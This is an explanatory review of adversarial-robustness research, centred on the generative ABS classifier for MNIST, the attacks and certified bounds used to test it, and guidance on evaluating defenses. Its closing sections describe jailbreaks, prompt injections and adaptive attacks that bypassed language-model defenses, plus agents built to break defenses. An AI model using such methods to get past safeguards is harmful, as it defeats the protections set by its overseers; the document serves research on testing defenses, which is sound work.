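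Earlier defenses, such as DefenseGAN, had also used generators, but only to clean up an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues note that this classifier, which ABS does not have, stays as vulnerable as before.

A further change keeps the model from being confident about meaningless images. The usual softmax compares the scores only with one another, so it can report near-certainty even when every digit explains the image terribly. ABS adds a small constant η to each term:

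p(y | x) = (exp(α·score(y)) + η) / Σ over digits c of (exp(α·score(c)) + η)

If the exponential term is 10⁻⁹ for one digit and 10⁻¹² for each of the other nine, the model without the constant η would be 99% confident in the first digit. With the group's value, η = 0.000039, every digit gets a probability of about 10%. η does not change which digit ranks highest, so it affects the model's confidence but not its accuracy under attack.

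The group also tested Binary ABS, which uses the same trained networks but rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. To improve accuracy, it multiplies each digit's score by a correction factor between 0.96 and 1.06.

### The attacks

An attacker cannot easily compute gradients for ABS, because its answer comes from a search. The group estimated them numerically, one pixel at a time, and used the estimates in several standard gradient attacks. They added transfer attacks, random noise and the Boundary Attack, and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. They also designed two new attacks.

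The Pointwise Attack is a decision-based attack designed to change as few pixels as possible. It turns random pixels black or white until the model misclassifies the image, then goes through the changed pixels and restores each one if the image stays adversarial. It stops when it can't restore any more. On ABS, random black and white noise alone had to change a median of 182.5 pixels, and ten runs of the Pointwise Attack reduced this to 22. A smaller set of pixels might still work, since the attack only checks that no single pixel can be restored.

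The Latent Descent attack exploits the structure of ABS. At each step it finds the most likely wrong digit, uses that digit's generator to produce the best match to the input, and moves the input 1% of the way toward that image. Once the model misclassifies the input, a binary search between the adversarial image and the original shrinks the perturbation.

### The results

All four models in the table classify about 99% of unaltered images correctly. Each cell gives the median distance over all attacks, followed by the robust accuracy at the budget in the column heading.

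| Model | L2 (budget 1.5) | L∞ (budget 0.3) | L0 (budget 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Madry and colleagues | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS was clearly the most robust model under L2, but almost useless at the L∞ budget of 0.3. An attacker who shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 moves it an L2 distance of 8.4, far more than the 2.3 that typically fools ABS. Binary ABS did much better under L∞ because rounding removes most small changes. The same rounding probably explains why it did worse under L2, since raising a black pixel to 0.5 has the same effect as turning it white but requires half the L2 change.

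The group's claim of state-of-the-art robustness under all three distances therefore holds only for the two variants together, and even then it depends on how robustness is measured. Madry and colleagues' network beat Binary ABS by 11 points at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the size it was trained for. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favored Binary ABS.

They also report that the smallest L2 perturbations for ABS often make sense to people, with the altered digit looking like something between the original and the wrong answer. They support this with sample images but did not test it on human viewers. The search for high-confidence noise succeeded on the other networks but failed on ABS.

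### How much robustness can ABS guarantee?

The distances in the table are only upper bounds. For ABS the group could also calculate a lower bound, a distance within which no L2 attack can succeed.

Ignore the penalty on unusual codes, and suppose that the closest image from the right digit's generator lies at a distance of 3 from the input, while the closest image from any other generator lies at 5. A perturbation of length ε can increase the distance of 3 to at most 3 + ε and reduce the distance of 5 to at least 5 − ε. The right digit keeps winning as long as 3 + ε is less than 5 − ε, so every perturbation shorter than 1 must fail. In general:

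guaranteed distance = (distance to the nearest wrong-digit image − distance to the right-digit image) / 2

This guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation. But it assumes that the model's search finds the global minimum, the closest image each generator can produce. If the search returns a wrong-digit image at distance 5 but another exists at 4, the true guarantee is only 0.5. Schott and colleagues have not proved that the search always finds the minimum, but they reasonably argue that their estimates are very tight because the search space is smooth and has only eight dimensions, and the search uses 8,000 random trials.

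The guaranteed distance averaged 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko. The attacks on ABS found a median distance of 2.3. Comparing a mean with a median is inexact, but the difference is large enough that stronger attacks could succeed at much smaller distances. Under L∞, the median guarantee was 0.06 and the attacks found a median of 0.23, so the true median lies between them if the search works as assumed.

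### Has anyone broken it?

Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS might have an "unfair advantage" because its gradients are difficult to compute. Their results add to this concern. Under L2, ABS kept 85% accuracy against Latent Descent, the attack they built for the model, and 83% against DeepFool with estimated gradients. Binary ABS kept 97% against Latent Descent but only 41% against DeepFool. Since a generic attack with estimated gradients was more effective than the specialized one, a better specialized attack probably exists.

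*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) describes an attack that approximates the gradient through the model's search for the best code. To compute this gradient, the attacker needs to know how the best code changes when the image changes, but existing attacks treat the code as fixed. Chen and colleagues let the model finish its search, move the code back by five gradient steps, and then run those steps forward again while tracking how each one depends on the image. This avoids differentiating the whole search.

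They demonstrated the benefit most fully on DefenseGAN. With an eight-dimensional code, their attack needed an average L2 distance of 5.76 on MNIST, while the older approach needed 11.60, which made the defense look twice as robust. They also found "holes" among the codes, where a generator produces images unlike anything in its training data, sometimes from a class absent from that data. Such holes would be a serious weakness in ABS, which relies on the generator for 3s being bad at producing 5s.

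Chen and colleagues report that their attack also breaks ABS better than Latent Descent, the group's own specialized attack. But they worked mainly with two-class problems, such as telling 3s from 5s, and with networks they had built themselves, whose codes had 32 dimensions on MNIST. No published attack appears to have reduced the L2 robustness of the original ten-digit model to that of an undefended network. Few people have tried, however, which weakens this as evidence that the model is robust. Researchers who want to try can use the group's released code or Rauber's later reimplementation, *Analysis by Synthesis*, which includes the raw data behind the published curves.

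### When the digit really changes

A different objection is that a model can be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that make people see a different digit but leave the model's answer the same. To turn an 8 into a 3, their program takes 3s from the training set, rotates, shifts and resizes them to find the closest match, and copies over only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit. The researchers made 100 images this way for each type of perturbation, altered others by hand, and asked 40 people to label them.

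On 55 of the 100 L0 images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit, after an average change of only about 26 pixels. The L∞ attack succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. The table shows how often each model agreed with the people on images whose digit had changed.

| Perturbation | Undefended network | Madry and colleagues | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
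| L0 | 80% | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| L∞, budget 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| L∞, budget 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% | 8% |

In every row, the undefended network agrees with human judgment most often, followed by ABS and then Binary ABS, though the L∞ rows use only a few dozen images. The group had measured 60% robust accuracy for Binary ABS at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but Tramèr and colleagues found that at this budget it agreed with people on only 8% of the changed digits. The two percentages come from different images, so the 8% does not replace the 60%, but it does show that a budget of 0.4 is too large for MNIST, because some of the answers counted as robust are wrong.

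The same problem affects the L0 result. Changing 26 pixels often produces a different digit, but it took a median of 36 to fool Binary ABS. Once a change is large enough to produce a different digit, a larger distance is no longer an improvement. ABS was supposed to avoid this because it models what each digit looks like, so it should recognize when an 8 has been changed into a 3. It recognized such changes in 58% of the L0 images, about as often as Madry's network.

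Tramèr and colleagues also repeated the Pointwise Attack with a limit of 25 pixels and got results consistent with the group's. ABS kept 43% accuracy and Binary ABS 63%, while Madry's network and an undefended one both fell to 0%. But adversarial training matched this with a more suitable distance. A network trained against perturbations limited in L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all pixel changes, reached 65%.

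### Beyond handwritten digits

Schott and colleagues acknowledged that ABS needs a separate generator and a separate search for every class, so the computation required grows with the number of classes. They also reported that in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS classified 54% of unaltered images correctly. The largest ordinary network in Madry's paper reached 95.2%.

A thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, traces the difficulty to two causes. First, a powerful generator can reproduce images from outside its own class, a flaw similar to the holes that Chen and colleagues found, so a good match no longer identifies the class. Second, it is hard to measure how similar two complex images are. ABS compares images pixel by pixel, which works for centered digits but poorly for photographs. In an ImageNet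 example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, which random noise can also do. The thesis describes remedies for both problems. An extended version of ABS, E-ABS, works on structured color images, and a better similarity measure significantly improved generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Researchers have since turned to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and produce much better images than the small autoencoders of 2018. Some use them as ABS uses its generators, choosing the class for which the model fits the image best. Others use them for purification, which cleans an image before it goes to an ordinary classifier, as DefenseGAN did.

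According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the robustness of diffusion models is particularly hard to test because the models behave randomly and their full gradients take a great deal of computation. The paper cites an earlier study that found the robustness gains from diffusion models to be overestimated, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat the randomness.

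An approach that needs less computation keeps a diffusion model frozen and trains a small classifier on its internal features. This is an ordinary classifier on top of a generative model, so it does not test the idea behind ABS. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports meaningful robustness for little computation, though the best adversarially trained networks are more robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the robust accuracy falls substantially when the attack averages over the model's randomness, so the 2025 result may overstate the robustness.

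According to the same 2026 paper, the most competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. The paper's method uses diffusion models to improve that training, both by generating extra images and by guiding the classifier's internal features. Combining the two techniques improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so the finished classifier avoids the slow search that ABS runs for every image.

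## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

ABS withstood the attacks its designers built for it, but few outsiders have tried to break it. Most defenses that outsiders have examined failed quickly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (February 2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues cited 17 papers, including Brendel and Bethge's comment on the saturated networks, that had found faulty or incomplete tests. They blamed much of this on the difficulty of security testing and wrote a guide to doing it properly.

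Four of the nine authors worked at Google Brain, three at MIT and two in Tübingen. They are listed by how much each contributed to the text, with Nicholas Carlini first, Brendel fourth and Rauber fifth.

### The principles

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for instance by replacing the whole image. A later attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the threat model. If a defense is claimed to resist L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger L2 perturbation does not refute that claim, though it may be worth publishing if it is small by another measure.

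The threat model should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it with queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

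A robust model has to withstand every attack the threat model allows, including ones nobody has invented. Running existing attacks at their default settings is therefore weak evidence, since their designers tuned them against older defenses. Carlini and colleagues ask the designers of a defense to try to break it themselves with adaptive attacks, which are built to target that particular defense. They also point out, citing the ABS paper, that no attack is best on every model.

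Finally, researchers should release their code and trained models. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined defenses from a 2018 conference, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them. Released code does not always run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers that described defenses and provided code, but could get the code from only 46 to run. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

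### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several tests in the guide's checklist need no knowledge of how the defense works, because they look for results that a sound evaluation could not produce. In this invented example, researchers attack a model with ten equally common classes under an L∞ constraint. The table gives the robust accuracy at three perturbation budgets.

| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 |
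|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 58% | 61% | 55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 66% | 60% | 52% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| Decision-based attack | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| All four, combined per image | 35% | 18% | 6% |

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise with the budget. Under FGSM, accuracy rises from 58% to 61%, which means the attack misses adversarial examples at the larger budget that it had already found at 8/255.

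PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM, because it takes many steps instead of one. At 8/255, however, 20 steps of PGD leave the model with 66% accuracy, which is higher than its accuracy under FGSM. Doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy to 60%, so the attack had not converged after 20. The guide recommends checking that doubling the number of steps no longer lowers accuracy.

A budget of 128/255 is just over half the brightness range, enough to turn every image into the same plain gray. The model must then give every image the same answer, which is right one time in ten. The gradient-based attacks leave accuracy at about 50%, so they miss adversarial examples that certainly exist. A similar limit applies to MNIST under L2. The median distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9, so DeepFool's median of 9.0 on Madry's network was already suspicious.

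If a decision-based attack does better than every gradient-based attack, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, because an attacker with the gradients has all the information a decision-based attacker has and more. The guide recommends trying at least one decision-based attack and lists the Boundary Attack as an option. Gradient-free attacks did poorly on models that behave randomly, so their failure on such models does not rule out gradient masking.

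In the last row, an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This applies the Foolbox paper's rule to robust accuracy and lowers the figure at 8/255 from 41% to 35%. A paper that reported only the 20-step PGD result would have claimed 66%. Even 35% is an upper bound, since a fifth attack might lower it further.

### What the checklist cannot do

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers not to follow it mechanically. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time, including Madry's, did not satisfy them all.

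They also concede that limits on L0, L2 or L∞ distance match real threats poorly. Someone trying to get malware past a detector needs the program to keep working, but has no reason to keep the change small. They defend these limits as exact enough for careful research, and argue that a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

The authors called the guide a "living document" and promised periodic updates because they expected the common mistakes to change. The changelog lists only one revision, made two days after the first version to explain the author order. If the changelog is complete, the advice has not changed since February 2019.

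### Thirteen defenses that had passed review

Almost no defense papers reported adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), including Brendel, examined whether the newer defenses were therefore robust. They chose thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them.

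They write that almost all thirteen defenses had already faced adaptive attacks, but by their own account at least three had not. One of the three combined many small classifiers by majority vote, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image gray, so the claim should have failed the guide's check immediately. At a budget of 0.031, a better attack cut the accuracy from 57% to 5%.

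A defense called k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch different units on and change the output abruptly. The gradient at one point is therefore useless a short distance away. Its designers had tested it against transfer attacks but not score-based or decision-based ones, and had not plotted accuracy against the allowed perturbation size. Tramèr and colleagues, using Foolbox, averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step. This reduced the accuracy of the strongest version, which also used adversarial training, from 50% to 0.16%, showing that the defense had made adversarial training less effective.

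Another defense trained several networks to disagree with one another, in the hope that no perturbation would fool them all. It did not mask gradients, and ordinary attacks were enough once someone ran them properly. The designers had used several attacks, but the attacks were nearly identical and ran for only 10 steps. Accuracy then fell in stages:

| Change to the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
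| Three times the step size | 26% |
| 250 steps instead of 10 | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The two failures needed different remedies, and Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have broken all thirteen defenses. They argue that someone can build a fragile model that resists any given attack, so resisting a published list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. They also found that the best attacks were usually simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried.

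Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not show what share of all defenses would fail. Some robustness also survived the attacks. One model that combined a defense with adversarial training fell from 57% to 43.9% accuracy under attack, about the same as adversarial training alone (42.5%), so the defense itself had added almost nothing. The designers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

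### Planting a weakness to test the attack

The 2019 checklist suggests trying new attacks on models built to be broken. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a test that uses the defended model itself. Tramèr and Carlini were the other two authors. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer, which converts internal features into class scores.
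2. Make random altered copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and at least one exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model.

The copies at the limit are adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness. An attack must succeed on at least 95% of images to pass. The researchers also try random perturbations, because the test is too easy if those succeed.

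They applied the test to thirteen published defenses, several of them from the 2020 study, and it flagged the original evaluations of eleven. Two of these defenses had not yet been broken. For one, the original attack found the planted weakness on only 4% of images because the code had let part of the network change its behavior during the attack. With this fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less. The other defense tried to detect adversarial examples, but its designers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector cut the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

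The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked correctly but moved images away from the model's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the mistake on misclassified images. The planted model makes no mistakes on clean images, so the test could not detect this flaw. In the other, random search found the weakness more than 75% of the time.

Four of the stronger attacks failed the test but still broke the defense. A low score therefore means that a better attack may exist, and a high score shows only that the attack can find this kind of weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues add that the test may be hard or impossible to adapt to classifiers based on generative models. ABS, the group's own defense, is such a classifier, so the test may not be usable on it.

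### Fixed test suites or hand-made attacks

Researchers still use the 2019 guide, sometimes for just one of its checks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) follows its advice to try a gradient-free attack. The attack exposed gradient masking in one type of model. On almost every model it was weaker than PGD, which the paper takes as a sign that there was no masking. But the attack used only 16 or 32 samples to estimate each gradient, so its weaker results are only modest evidence that masking was absent.

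There is a good case for using standard suites of attacks, such as AutoAttack, instead. They make results comparable, require little expertise, and stop designers from choosing a weak attack for their own defense. Researchers have also used them to correct many inflated claims. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, recounts in the survey *AUTO-ART* that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 models and measured lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. The variety of attacks in the suite also matters. For one defense in the 2022 study, accuracy was 8.2% under AutoAttack's improved version of PGD but 0.7% under another of its attacks.

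But a fixed suite of attacks can fail badly on a defense its designers did not foresee. AutoAttack was tested on four of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject inputs. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a newer example, in which defenses add dummy classes to absorb perturbed images. A standard attack tries to push an image out of its correct class, and the easiest way to do so is to push it into a dummy class, which does not harm the defense. The attack registers this as a success and stops searching for a harmful misclassification, so the defense appears more robust than it is.

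Hand-made attacks avoid this, but they take skill and effort for each new defense, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker lacked imagination. The stronger attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* lowered AutoAttack's L2 figures only slightly on average, so a suite like AutoAttack is a reasonable way to rank familiar kinds of models. But the robustness reported for a defense with a new mechanism can be wrong by 50 points, so its designers should have to show an attack built for it.

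Recent re-evaluations support this caution. Talluri cites 2025 studies in which purification with diffusion models failed once the testers computed the gradients correctly and ran the defense enough times to account for its randomness. Another study found that TRADES, the method behind the winning defense in the 2018 challenge, can mask gradients under some training settings. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up against adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on clean images. Defenses with mathematical guarantees also hold up, but they usually cover only perturbations too small for people to see.

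Automation may eventually narrow the gap between the two approaches. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAdvExBench tested this by giving AI agents a paper and its code and asking them to break the defense. One agent broke 75% of the simplified versions written for teaching but only 13% of the real implementations, where the best agent broke 21%. AI systems have improved a lot since that study, so its low scores are weak evidence about current ones. In *Claudini* (2026), research agents discovered attacks on language models that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. This weakens the 2020 claim, though improving attacks on a benchmark is not quite the same as working out why an unfamiliar defense resists them.

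### Do these standards carry over to language models?

Attackers try to make language models ignore their safeguards (jailbreaks) or follow instructions hidden in material the models read (prompt injections). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that defenses against both need adaptive testing. They bypassed twelve such defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original evaluations had found rates near zero. They considered adaptive testing of these defenses worse than testing of image classifiers had been a decade earlier.

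Some later work has adopted this lesson. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on defenses for language models that look up documents before answering, cites the thirteen broken defenses and follows the rule that the attacker must know the defense and be free to change strategy. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated benchmark for agents, found that defenses built into the system around the model were the most robust. It notes that an earlier study tested only prompting, training and filtering defenses, so their failure does not show that every defense fails.

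The principle of adaptive testing is easier to apply to language models than the measurements are. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image attack has a clear goal and limit, such as causing a wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 8/255. A harmful answer has no exact definition, and the language models that researchers often use as judges can make mistakes or be fooled. Any text may serve as an attack, so there is no natural budget to plot accuracy against. Gradient-based searches also work poorly on text, and people still found many of the strongest attacks by hand, so comparing gradient-based with gradient-free attacks is a much less informative check. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

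Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. Researchers may simply have moved from toy problems to real ones, newer models seem harder to attack, and stopping a model from ever giving certain information might be easier than making it label every image correctly. They reply that an attacker can split a request for harmful information into innocent-looking questions, and that making attacks rarer on average does not protect against the worst case. For scientific work, they recommend narrower, exactly defined problems, like the small perturbations studied in images. They accept that demonstrating real attacks is still useful, even when nobody can measure the harm precisely.
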